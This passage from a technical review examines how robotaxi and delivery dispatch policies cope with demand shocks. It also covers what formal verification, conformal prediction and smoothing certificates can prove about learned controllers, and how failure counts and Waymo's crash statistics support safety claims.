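The best method beat a plan based on a simple average of previous days by less than four seconds. Such a plan should fail badly when demand changes suddenly, so the small gap suggests that the test contained no shock. Li and colleagues acknowledge that demand in their data was highly regular and recommend testing their method on less regular patterns. They also tried several settings for some methods and reported the best result for each, so differences this small could reflect the choice of settings for that one morning.

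Transferring a policy to another city is a different test from a sudden change in demand. *Robo-taxi Fleet Coordination at Scale via Reinforcement Learning* (Tresca, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) presents a policy designed to work with road networks of different shapes, partly because training a new one for every city is expensive. It sets out separate tests for new cities, disruption from special events and more detailed traffic simulation. Separating them makes sense, because a policy could do well in a new city but badly during a sudden event, or the reverse. A company entering a new city can collect data and adjust the policy before launch, while a sudden event at home leaves no time for that.

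A useful shock test would therefore specify what changes, by how much, and when the policy receives information about the change. It would report results separately for the affected area and hours, and measure how long service takes to recover.

### When delivery demand changes

Food-delivery companies can absorb part of a surge by giving each courier more orders at once. Suppose a courier takes 30 minutes to deliver one order and 40 minutes to deliver two together. Combining orders raises the courier's output from two deliveries an hour to three, though some customers wait longer. This extra capacity runs out when couriers are carrying as much as they can. Combining orders doesn't help if restaurants are the bottleneck, because couriers then spend the time they save waiting for food.

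DoorDash's learned policy can change the weight on delivery speed by at most 20%, which also limits how far it can respond to a surge. The policy learned from a few days of data, which are unlikely to have included a severe storm.

Meituan's system can respond more directly by becoming more cautious in extreme weather, but its published results don't show how much that helps in a storm.

Learned route predictions can also go out of date. If a flood closes an underpass, couriers will avoid it immediately, but Meituan's model may keep predicting routes through it until it gets new data. The system would then assign orders using predicted arrival times that are too early.

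To test how a routing method handles a sudden shift in demand, researchers need to change where orders come from as well as how many there are. A hundred orders from one tower block require very different routes from a hundred spread across a district. If a method works well only when orders come from the usual places, adding more orders there won't reveal the problem.

### What simulators leave out about people

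*RideGym* (Zhao, Hu and Li, 2026) presents a public simulator in which researchers can compare dispatch methods under the same conditions. The simulator can run an hour with thousands of vehicles and tens of thousands of orders in less than a minute. Vehicles follow the shortest routes on a real road network, without congestion or accidents. Riders cancel if they wait too long for a match, and every vehicle serves the platform's objective instead of its driver's.

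Real drivers can refuse trips, log off or drive to a busy area on their own. Riders may cancel after a match, request another car or stay where they are. These responses could ease a shortage or make it worse. For example, higher fares might bring more drivers to a stadium, but if too many go there, other districts may run short.

Jusup and colleagues also assume that drivers always follow repositioning instructions. Their results depend on vehicles waiting in places with few riders, but a driver who earns nothing while waiting has good reason to leave. The researchers expect this problem to shrink as fleets become autonomous. Until then, a company that wants a similar reserve of human drivers may have to pay them to wait.

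Small differences between methods in a simulator also call for caution, because Zhao and colleagues found that changing the random variation used for exploration during training could change which method performed best, even in the same simulator.

### Adapting quickly or preparing for the worst

Fast adaptation doesn't require anyone to predict the shock. Its main weakness is the time drivers take to relocate. Lyft's values can change within seconds, but its matcher moves drivers only by assigning them trips, so it can send more drivers to the city centre only when riders want to go there. This is partly why market measures took two to three hours to settle after Lyft switched the algorithm on. That delay hardly matters when a shift in demand lasts for months, but a one-hour surge would be over before the drivers were in place.

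Sending empty vehicles is quicker, though they still need time to travel. If a concert ends at 10 pm and the system takes five minutes to detect the surge, available cars that are 20 minutes away won't arrive until 10:25. Cars already waiting nearby could start picking people up at 10:00.

Keeping cars nearby lowers vehicle utilisation. In Jusup and colleagues' simulation, raising p from 0 to 0.5 reduced it by less than 5% in the best case. In the smaller surge, the constrained policies served roughly 400 to 700 more requests than the baselines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reserve adds 500 trips in each hour with a surge and loses 50 in every other hour. It then avoids a net loss of trips only if at least one hour in 11 has a surge. Few places have surges that often, but a company could keep the reserve only on evenings with a scheduled event.

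Planning for the worst case also helps only if the plan includes the shock that happens. Li and colleagues limited demand in each zone to a forecast range and added a limit on the total:

|Σ(rᵢ − μᵢ)| ≤ Γ,

where rᵢ is the actual demand in zone i and μᵢ the forecast. In the setting with the shortest waits, Γ was 9. The plan therefore covered cases where demand across all 63 zones differed from the forecast by no more than nine requests in five minutes. It would not have covered a large crowd leaving a concert.

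Another method in the same study planned for a set of possible demand distributions based on earlier days. If a zone had no requests at a particular time on any of those days, the set ruled out future requests there at that time. The researchers had to add data from the five minutes before and after to make the problem solvable. This fills gaps in the data for ordinary mornings but can't account for an event in a place that is always quiet.

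Wider ranges protect against more possibilities but can make ordinary service worse. Li and colleagues compared ranges meant to contain 50%, 75% and 95% of outcomes, and got the shortest waits with 75%. A range wide enough for a concert in every zone would be even wider, and the plan would hold back vehicles for dozens of concerts, most of which wouldn't happen. Companies can avoid much of this problem by widening the range only where they know of an event. They have no such warning of a sudden metro closure, so they need some spare vehicles nearby to serve the first riders while the system updates its values and sends more.

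## What can be proved about a learned policy?

A policy that handles a thousand simulated demand surges may fail in the next one, and an adversarial search may miss failures that exist. A certificate can cover every condition in a perturbation set, including untested ones. But it is a proof about a mathematical model, so it applies to a real car or fleet only where the model's assumptions hold.

### Bounding every possible path

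Reachability analysis computes the states that a system could enter from a given set of starting states. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write one step of the system as

x′ = x + (f(x) + Bu(x) + e)δ.

Here x is the present state, u(x) the action that a neural network chooses, e any disturbance from a permitted set and δ the length of the step. The function f and the matrix B describe the physics. If Xₜ is the set of states the system could be in after t steps, and Aₜ is the set of unsafe ones, the safety claim is

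Xₜ ∩ Aₜ = ∅ for every t from 0 to T,

meaning that the two sets never overlap. A second condition requires every starting state to lead to a goal within T steps.

Tools can rarely compute Xₜ exactly, so they compute a larger set that certainly contains it. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, neither does Xₜ. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the policy may be unsafe or the bounds may be too loose.

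Loose bounds can grow quickly. Suppose a car starts up to 1 metre to either side of the lane's centre, and the policy halves that distance at each step. A crude tool treats the car's position and the policy's correction as unrelated, so it allows for a car that is 1 metre off and moves another 0.5 metres the wrong way. Its bound therefore grows by half at every step. After ten steps the car is within a millimetre of the centre, while the bound is nearly 58 metres. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, notes that early tools for systems with neural controllers often had large errors from over-approximation.

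Newer tools preserve much of the connection between position and correction by bounding each part of the calculation with straight lines. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how one verifier does this. The verifier tries to prove that a safety margin is positive for every state in a box, a set in which each variable has its own range. Many networks contain ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For inputs between −1 and 1, the line (x + 1)/2 is an upper bound on the output. At x = 0 the line gives 0.5 and the unit gives 0, and that gap may be enough to make the proof fail. Splitting the range at 0 removes the gap, because the unit is exactly linear on each side.

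The verifier first searches for a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes the bounds. If those are inconclusive, it splits the box and tries again on the pieces. It stops when it has proved the property everywhere, found a counterexample or run out of time. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

Proving something about the network alone is easier than proving that the whole system is safe. In a car, for example, each output affects the next input, so small errors can add up. Most tasks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) concern only the network, such as showing that an image classifier gives the same answer when the image contains a little noise.

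### How large a system the tools can handle

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition for tools that verify a neural network together with the system it controls. In one task, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's speed. The car ahead brakes at about 2 metres per second squared, and the tool must prove that, for the next five seconds, the gap stays above 10 metres plus the distance the controlled car travels in 1.4 seconds.

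The range of starting conditions is narrow. The rear car starts at 30 to 30.2 metres per second and the car ahead at 32 to 32.2, with a gap of 79 to 100 metres between them. A successful proof therefore doesn't cover a rear car that starts at 29 metres per second, or a car ahead that makes an emergency stop.

Akinwande and colleagues compared their tool, CLIPPER, with five others on twelve tasks from the previous year's competition. The table shows how long each proof took on five of the tasks.

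| Task | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | Fastest other tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 10.0 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | 2.4 s |
| Simple car (unicycle model) | 4 | 50 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | No proof | No proof |
| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 50 | No proof | No proof |

CLIPPER proved six of the eight claims that appear to be true. It also computed reachable sets for an aircraft with 12 state variables, but sampled flights showed that the safety claim for that aircraft was false. The largest systems with a completed proof therefore had six state variables. The walking policy for Spot takes 48 numbers as input. No tool succeeded on the docking task, which has only four variables, so size isn't the only obstacle.

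All these proofs cover the state only at the end of each step. In the cruise-control task a step lasts 0.1 seconds, during which the car moves about 3 metres. Some of the tools also work in continuous time, where their results may differ.

Verification gets harder quickly as the number of variables grows. A tool that divides each variable's range into ten parts has 100 boxes to check for two variables, a million for six and a trillion for twelve. Good tools split only where they need to, but the growth remains a problem. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) tries to reduce it by combining the usual forward analysis with a backward one, which computes the earlier states that lead to a given set. The paper reports that the combination performs better.

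### Lyapunov and barrier functions

A reachability proof of this kind covers a fixed number of steps. A Lyapunov function can support a claim about all future time without following any path. It assigns each state x a number V(x), which works rather like the energy of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. If g(x) is the next state under the policy and x* is the target state, such as standing upright, the conditions are

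V(x*) = 0, and for every other x, V(x) > 0 and V(g(x)) < V(x).

Engineers propose a function V, sometimes by training a second neural network alongside the policy. A verifier then checks that V decreases at every step from any state in a box. The next state could still lie outside the box, where V hasn't been checked, so engineers look for a region {x : V(x) ≤ c} that fits inside the box. A system that starts in this region can't leave it, because V would have to rise. Since the verifier accepts only boxes, Li and colleagues have it check that each state in the box either lies outside the region or satisfies the decrease condition. They also allow a small tolerance at the target, where V can't decrease further.

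The proof depends on the model of the physics. Suppose x is a robot's position error and the policy subtracts 1.5x at every step. The next error is −0.5x, so V(x) = x² falls by three-quarters each time and the robot settles. If commands take effect one step late, the error follows

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 1.5xₜ₋₁.

The errors are 1, −0.5, −2, −1.25, 1.75 and 3.6, and the swings keep growing. The original proof is correct, but it doesn't apply to a robot with that delay.

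Published examples are small. The introductory example in Li and colleagues' tutorial has two state variables. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) used a larger one, a drone that moves only in a vertical plane and is controlled by a shallow network. In a harder version, a second network estimates the drone's state from its sensors. The team behind the alpha-beta-CROWN verifier proposed this benchmark. They drew random parts of the drone's operating region and adjusted their size to make the tasks suitably difficult for the time limit. Each task covers only part of the region, so solving one does not certify the drone for the whole region.

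A barrier function supports a different claim, that the system never enters a dangerous state. It assigns each state a number h(x) that is negative for every dangerous state, and the proof has to show that

if h(x) ≥ 0, then h(g(x)) ≥ 0.

A system that starts with h at or above zero then keeps it there forever, but this doesn't guarantee useful progress, since a parked car also meets the condition.

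### Checking each action before it happens

Proving the barrier condition for a large network may be impossible. Engineers can instead add a runtime filter, which checks each action the policy outputs and substitutes a fallback action if the original would break the condition. They then have to prove only that the filter and the fallback work, however large or opaque the policy is.

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v and can brake at a metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is v²/(2a), so with a gap of d metres a suitable barrier function is

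h = d − v²/(2a).

The filter lets the policy drive if h will still be at least zero after the next action. Otherwise it brakes fully. The gap and the stopping distance then shrink by the same amount, so h doesn't fall and the car stops in time.

A car travelling at 15 metres per second needs 18.75 metres to stop on a dry road, where it brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If rain reduces the braking to 3 metres per second squared, it needs 37.5 metres. A filter designed for the dry road still applies the brakes only when the obstacle is 18.75 metres away, so the car hits it at 10.6 metres per second.

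Engineers could design the filter to assume the road is always wet. The car would be safe on both surfaces but slower on dry ones. At 20 metres from the obstacle, the filter would limit it to 11 metres per second instead of 15.5. A filter that estimates friction could safely allow higher speeds on dry roads, provided the estimate is right before the car needs to brake.

The filter also relies on the car's sensors. If they overestimate the gap by 2 metres, the car hits the obstacle at 4.9 metres per second even on a dry road. If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 metres per second, h is negative from the start, so the proof doesn't cover this case.

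Many tasks have no simple formula for danger. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) studies a robot that handles a bottle. The robot's diffusion policy is a network that turns random noise into a short sequence of movements. If a learned model predicts that the movements are likely to cause a spill, a fallback controller takes over. Since the prediction can be wrong, the researchers calibrate this trigger with a statistical method called conformal prediction.

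### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction needs no knowledge of what happens inside a network. Engineers choose a score that is higher when things go worse, such as the largest error a car makes on a trip in predicting pedestrians' positions. They record the score on n trips and sort the results. The threshold q is the result at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. Then

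P(next score ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α.

With 99 trips and an α of 0.05, q is the 95th smallest score. If q is 0.8 metres, the prediction error should exceed 0.8 metres on at most 5% of trips, and the planner can allow for errors up to that size.

If the next trip comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. This proof requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the order of the trips wouldn't change their joint probability.

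Successive moments within one trip are not exchangeable in this way, because an error now makes an error in the next second more likely. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) therefore calibrates its failure detector on the scores from whole trajectories. A threshold that holds at 95% of individual moments could be of little use, since it would hold throughout a 100-moment trip less than 1% of the time if the moments were independent.

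The method works on networks of any size, including policies far too large for reachability analysis, but its guarantee is weaker. If a tenth of trips are at night, a policy could reach a 95% success rate while failing on half of the night trips and none of the day trips. The 95% is also an average over all the sets of calibration trips that engineers might have collected. With 99 trips, the true rate for any one set typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses a stricter form, in which the rate is at least 1 − α for all but a small, stated fraction of calibration sets.

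The same paper points out that a threshold is valid only for the policy that produced the calibration data. A new policy takes the robot to different places, where it makes different errors. Acting on the threshold can also invalidate it. If a car starts leaving pedestrians more room, they may walk differently, and the old prediction errors would no longer apply. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) raises the same concern for groups of robots that update their safety margins.

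One remedy is to prove that changing the policy can raise the score by at most b, and to use q + b as the new threshold. Proving this may be hard for a large network. A company that retrains its policy weekly, as Uber does with its value function, would need a new bound or a new set of calibration trips every week.

Changes in the surroundings cause a similar problem. If a tenth of trips now take place in heavy rain and the threshold fails on all of them, a 95% rate falls to 85.5%. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) allows for such changes by enlarging the range of predicted paths. If the worst path in the range breaks a safety rule, an override takes control. The guarantee holds only if the new conditions are within a stated statistical distance of the old ones. Other methods give more weight to calibration trips that resemble the new conditions,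 but *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that the probabilities needed for this weighting are hard to estimate when the data have many dimensions. Its own method assumes that engineers start with a safe policy.

If trajectories are exchangeable, the probability that the bottle-handling robot's system accepts a movement that would cause a spill is guaranteed to be at most α. This guarantee covers only the alarm, so the fallback must still be able to prevent the spill after the alarm sounds. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) instead tests the policy and filter together. It uses independent runs that start from the conditions expected in use, and derives a probability of safety from the number of failures.

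### Guarantees against false observations

Conformal prediction covers ordinary variation. Smoothing gives a probability that holds even if an adversary manipulates what the policy observes. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, add fresh Gaussian noise to every observation before the policy receives it. They then run many episodes and estimate the probability p that the total reward passes a chosen threshold. If the noise has standard deviation σ, their theorem states that

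P(reward passes the threshold under attack) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The budget B limits all the adversary's errors together. Squaring every error in every observation of the episode, adding up the squares and taking the square root must give at most B.

Suppose the reward passes the threshold with probability p = 0.95 under noise of scale σ = 0.2, and B is also 0.2. Φ⁻¹(0.95) is about 1.645, and subtracting B/σ = 1 leaves 0.645. The reward therefore still passes with probability at least Φ(0.645), or about 0.74. In practice, researchers estimate p from a limited number of episodes, so they use a cautious estimate and get a slightly lower guarantee.

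Noise helps because an adversary's error of 0.2 is hard to distinguish from noise of the same size. The error therefore can't change the outcome very much more often than the noise already does. The adversary may watch the policy and save its budget for critical moments. Kumar and colleagues prove that even the best such strategy does no better, in the worst case, than using the whole budget on one number in the first observation.

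Earlier certificates required the policy to choose the same action with and without the errors at every step. This is stricter than necessary. In the video game Pong, for example, the paddle's movement hardly matters while the ball is travelling away from it. Kumar and colleagues instead certify the total reward, so the policy can choose some wrong actions without losing the guarantee.

The method was tested on two simple control tasks and two video games, with observations no larger than game images of 84 by 84 pixels. In Pong and a pole-balancing task, the guaranteed average reward was higher than the reward ordinary policies achieved under an actual attack. But the Pong test ended after one point, or about 100 steps, and the guarantees did not extend well to full games.

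A budget for a whole episode leaves little for each step when the episode is long. If an adversary spreads a budget of 0.2 evenly over 100 images of this size, each pixel changes by about 0.0002. Wei and colleagues tested driving policies on left turns against much larger attacks. Their adversary could change each of 26 readings by up to 0.05 at five steps, for a total ℓ2 norm of up to 0.57. With the same noise and the same p, the guaranteed probability for an attack of that size would be only 0.11.

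More noise makes B/σ smaller but also makes the task harder. If σ doubles to 0.4 and p stays at 0.95, the guarantee for a budget of 0.2 rises to 0.87. If the extra noise lowers p to 0.8, the guarantee falls to 0.63. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) describes lost reward as an obstacle to smoothing in practice, and trains policies to raise the reward that smoothing can guarantee.

The theorem covers only false observations, so a policy with a strong smoothing certificate can still slip on ice.

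### A charging limit for an electric fleet

Certificates for dispatch have to cover a whole fleet. *A Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning Framework for Constrained Urban EV Dispatch* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents PD-RSAC, a controller for 1,000 simulated electric taxis in New York. Every five minutes, each taxi can serve a rider, move to a neighbouring zone or charge. Together, the chargers may draw at most 7,000 kilowatts from the local grid.

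The controller combines a filter with robust training. Its learned policy proposes an action for every taxi, and an optimiser then looks for the plan with the highest value of

revenue − driving cost − electricity cost − μ × (distance from the proposal),

where μ sets how closely the plan should follow the policy. The plan must respect the power limit, the number of charging points and the energy in each battery. The optimiser has three seconds per decision. If it finds no valid plan in that time, a simple greedy rule assigns the taxis one at a time, starting with those that have the least charge. This rule allocates only the power that remains, so it too stays within the limit.

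The filter therefore guarantees that charging stays within the limit, whatever the policy proposes. In the experiments, charging under PD-RSAC peaked at 6,999 kilowatts, compared with 14,465 under an ordinary SAC policy without a filter. MAPPO, also unfiltered, peaked at only about 3,000 kilowatts, but nothing guaranteed that it would stay below the limit.

This proof scales to 1,000 vehicles because nobody has to analyse the neural network or predict demand. It would still hold after a demand shock, since the limit applies to the controller's own commands. But it assumes that the chargers follow those commands. If each drew 1% more power than instructed, the peak would be 7,069 kilowatts. The battery guarantee requires more of the model to be accurate, because a taxi forced into a long detour may use more energy than the optimiser allowed for.

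### The bound on lost value

Nguyen and colleagues also give a bound for changes in demand and travel times. They consider every probability distribution within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the recorded data. If a small change in conditions can alter the value by at most L times the size of the change, then

worst-case average value ≥ average value in the data − Lρ.

The researchers chose a ρ of 0.3 but report no value for L, which is called a Lipschitz constant, so the bound doesn't yield an amount of money. The maximum loss would be $300 if L were $1,000 per unit of distance, and $300,000 if L were $1 million. The loss is also measured by a neural network's estimate of future reward, which may differ from the profit the fleet would make.

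The radius is also hard to interpret because, under the paper's distance measure, a smooth change across neighbouring zones is smaller than an isolated one. A radius that covers a busy evening across the city may therefore not cover a crowd leaving a concert, which is a sharp local change.

During training, PD-RSAC searches for bad conditions and uses the target

y = r − λρ + min over ξ of [γ^Δ V(ξ) + λd(ξ, ξ̂)].

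Here r is the immediate reward, ξ̂ is the recorded pattern of demand and travel times, and ξ is an alternative pattern at distance d from it. V(ξ) is the estimated value of the state that would follow, Δ is the number of steps the action takes, and λ is a penalty for moving away from the record. If the search finds the true minimum, the target is never higher than the true worst case, for any λ.

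But PD-RSAC only approximates the minimum, because it starts at the recorded pattern and takes a fixed number of small steps downhill, so it can miss a worse pattern further away. Suppose, ignoring r and the discount, that the recorded pattern is worth 100 and a worse pattern at a distance of 1 is worth 80. If ρ is 0.3, an adversary can give the worse pattern a probability of 0.3, so the true worst-case average is 94. If λ is 10 and the search finds the worse pattern, the formula gives 80 + 10 − 3 = 87, which is safely below 94. If the search misses it, the formula gives 100 − 3 = 97, which is too optimistic.

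The paper also proves that repeated exact updates would converge. The operator printed in that theorem takes the most favourable pattern instead of the least favourable. This looks like a slip, since the same argument works for the least favourable one. In practice the updates are not exact, because neural networks only approximate the values.

### Separating the filter from robust training

In the experiments, the filter mattered much more than the robust training. Nguyen and colleagues removed each component in turn and also tested a SAC baseline with neither component. The table gives net profit in the test.

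| | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the optimiser | $0.63 million | $0.66 million |
| With the optimiser | $1.18 million | $1.22 million |

The optimiser added about $0.55 million and robust training $0.03–0.04 million. The paper reports a single total for each version, so a difference of about 3% could come from chance in training. When the researchers kept robust training but replaced their distance measure with one that ignores the map, profit was $1.14 million, less than without robust training.

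The optimiser searches for profitable trips as well as enforcing safety limits, so it can improve on the policy's proposals even when they break no limit. To measure the effect of enforcing the limits alone, researchers could test a version that ignores revenue and changes each proposal only as much as the limits require.

None of these results measures robustness to a shift in demand. Nguyen and colleagues trained the controller on the first 24 days of their data and tested it on the remaining seven. They describe the test demand as unseen, but they didn't add a surge, close a road or move requests to unusual places. A fairer test of the robust training would apply such changes to all four versions in the table and compare how much profit each loses.

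## What can be concluded from counting failures?

When a policy is too large to verify, its developers can still run it many times and count the failures. This works for a network of any size and does not require a model of the physics. However, a policy that never failed in the trials may still have a failure rate well above zero, and the count is weak evidence of how the policy performs in conditions the trials did not include.

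### The rule of three

Suppose a robot fails each trial independently with probability p. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 50 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 6%. Whatever the true rate is, this method gives a bound below it at most 5% of the time. The approximation gets worse with fewer trials. For the humanoid that opened a push door in 11 of 11 trials, the rule gives 27% and the exact equation 24%. Both bounds are above 20%, so 11 successes can't rule out a failure rate of one in five.

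For driving, each mile can count as a trial. Showing that a fleet causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles without a death. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) made this argument using the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

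A safe fleet can easily fail this test. If its true death rate is half the human one, it has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how many miles a fleet needs to show that it is safer than human drivers when some deaths occur:

n = λ × ((z₁ + z₂) / (λ₀ − λ))².

Here λ₀ is the human death rate per mile and λ is the fleet's. z₁ is 1.645 for 95% confidence, and z₂ is 0.842 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A fleet 20% safer than human drivers would need to drive over 11 billion miles to show it, and one 5% safer would need 215 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety before release by test driving alone.

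Larger differences are much easier to detect. A fleet with a fifth of the human death rate would have an 87% chance of showing that it is safer within about 580 million miles, even if the test allowed two deaths. Injuries are also far more common than deaths. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the zero-failure test takes only 3.9 million miles. (Importance sampling in simulation can need even less driving, but its answer depends on the traffic model.)

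### Comparing two robot policies

Most robots fail some of their trials, so engineers need an interval for the failure rate. The exact 95% binomial interval contains the failure rates that are reasonably consistent with the result. If the true rate were at the upper end of the interval, the chance of seeing no more failures than were observed would be 2.5%, and at the lower end, the chance of seeing at least that many would also be 2.5%. A robot that fails 5 of 50 trials has a 95% interval of 3% to 22% for its failure rate. With 10 failures, the interval is 10% to 34%.

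The results are only weak evidence that the first robot's policy is better. If both policies had a true success rate of 85%, a gap of at least five successes in 50 trials would occur by chance in about a fifth of comparisons.

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, report that researchers typically run only 10 to 60 trials in each setting, because someone has to reset the scene every time. If researchers respond to an unclear result by running more trials and testing again, they increase the chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist. Suppose two policies are equally good, and researchers test for a difference at the 5% level after every 10 trials, up to 50, stopping at the first significant result. They will wrongly conclude that one policy is better about 14% of the time.

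A simple remedy is to test at the 1% level on each of the five looks, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. This is wasteful, because the looks share most of their data. Snyder and colleagues designed a more efficient sequential test called STEP. After n trials of each policy, it uses n and the two success counts to decide whether to stop. The rules keep the chance of wrongly declaring the new policy better below a chosen limit, across all looks and for every pair of success rates in which it isn't better. Within that limit, STEP minimises

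E[number of trials] + c × (chance of missing a real difference),

where c sets how much a missed difference matters. If the evidence is still weak at the agreed maximum number of trials, the test gives no verdict. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier sequential methods. Like the binomial interval, it assumes that trials are independent and come from the same mix of conditions.

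### What Waymo's mileage shows

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its cars' crashes with those of human drivers and counts all crashes, whoever was at fault.

| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
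|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

These rates imply about 183 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. The reduction was 96% for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections and 48% for front-to-rear injury crashes.

The most recent peer-reviewed study that Waymo cites, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covered 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, the study found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. Waymo uses the same methods for its newer figures, but those have not been peer-reviewed.

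The human benchmark comes from police reports and traffic estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo raises the human injury rate because drivers don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and Waymo's reduction 74%. Waymo doesn't apply this correction to the other two benchmarks in the table.

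The other adjustment is for place. If wᵢ is the share of Waymo's miles driven in area i and cᵢ the human crash rate there, then

adjusted benchmark = Σ wᵢcᵢ.

Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. They do 20% of their driving downtown, so they average 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown should be compared with 4.8, the rate human drivers would have on the same mix of streets. If the fleet has three crashes per million miles, its rate is higher than the human average but 37.5% lower than this adjusted benchmark. Waymo lacks the data to make a similar adjustment for time of day.

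### Independent checks and criticism

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They read the crash reports that companies must file with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Its rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. The injury-crash rate was 81% lower. The study is a preprint and relies on Waymo's own mileage figures, but it defines a crash differently and still finds a large reduction.

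Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objects that the study sets 89 Waymo crashes (including those with a supervisor in the car) against more than 24 million human ones, and doubts that the comparison means much. Waymo's general answer to this kind of objection is that uncertainty depends almost entirely on the smaller group. The arithmetic supports Waymo. For x crashes in one group and y in the other, an approximate 95% interval for the ratio of their rates is

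ratio × e^(±1.96√(1/x + 1/y)).

With x = 64 and y = 900,509, the second fraction hardly matters. The interval, which accounts only for chance, runs from 0.25 to 0.40, a reduction of 60% to 75%.

Small counts make some of the detailed results useless. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, based on two Waymo crashes. A 95% interval for Waymo's rate would run from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but it was based on three crashes, so the true rate could be less than half the human rate or more than triple it.

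The choice of benchmark is a more serious problem. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains part of this fivefold gap. Much of the rest is probably because Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive, while Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area. This may also be why they found only 35% fewer crashes of all kinds in San Francisco. But Waymo's own injury crash rate there, 0.67, is 47% below even the lower benchmark, although it includes every alleged injury and the benchmark leaves out unreported crashes.

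Robotaxis also drive many miles empty, so fewer people are in them to get hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes of driverless cars from several companies with crashes of human-driven cars. Someone was injured in 66% of the human-driven crashes, 28% of the driverless ones and 44% of the driverless ones with passengers. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity, although trips with passengers may also differ in route and speed.

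Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injuries. A rough calculation also suggests that empty cars can't explain the whole result. If Waymo's cars were empty for half their miles and never had an injury crash while empty, occupied cars would have 1.34 injury crashes per million miles, still 64% below the human benchmark.

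A final objection, from Teoh and colleagues, is that human crash rates include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating the average does not make a fleet "safe". Waymo agrees that these figures don't establish what is safe enough. One stricter benchmark uses insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re that covered 25.3 million Waymo miles. The study found 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human-driven cars of the latest generation.

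### Other robotaxi companies

Nobody can make the same comparison for most other fleets. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, including supervised driving. Without mileage, these counts can't show which company's cars crash more often. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) criticises the federal system for requiring companies to report crashes but not miles.

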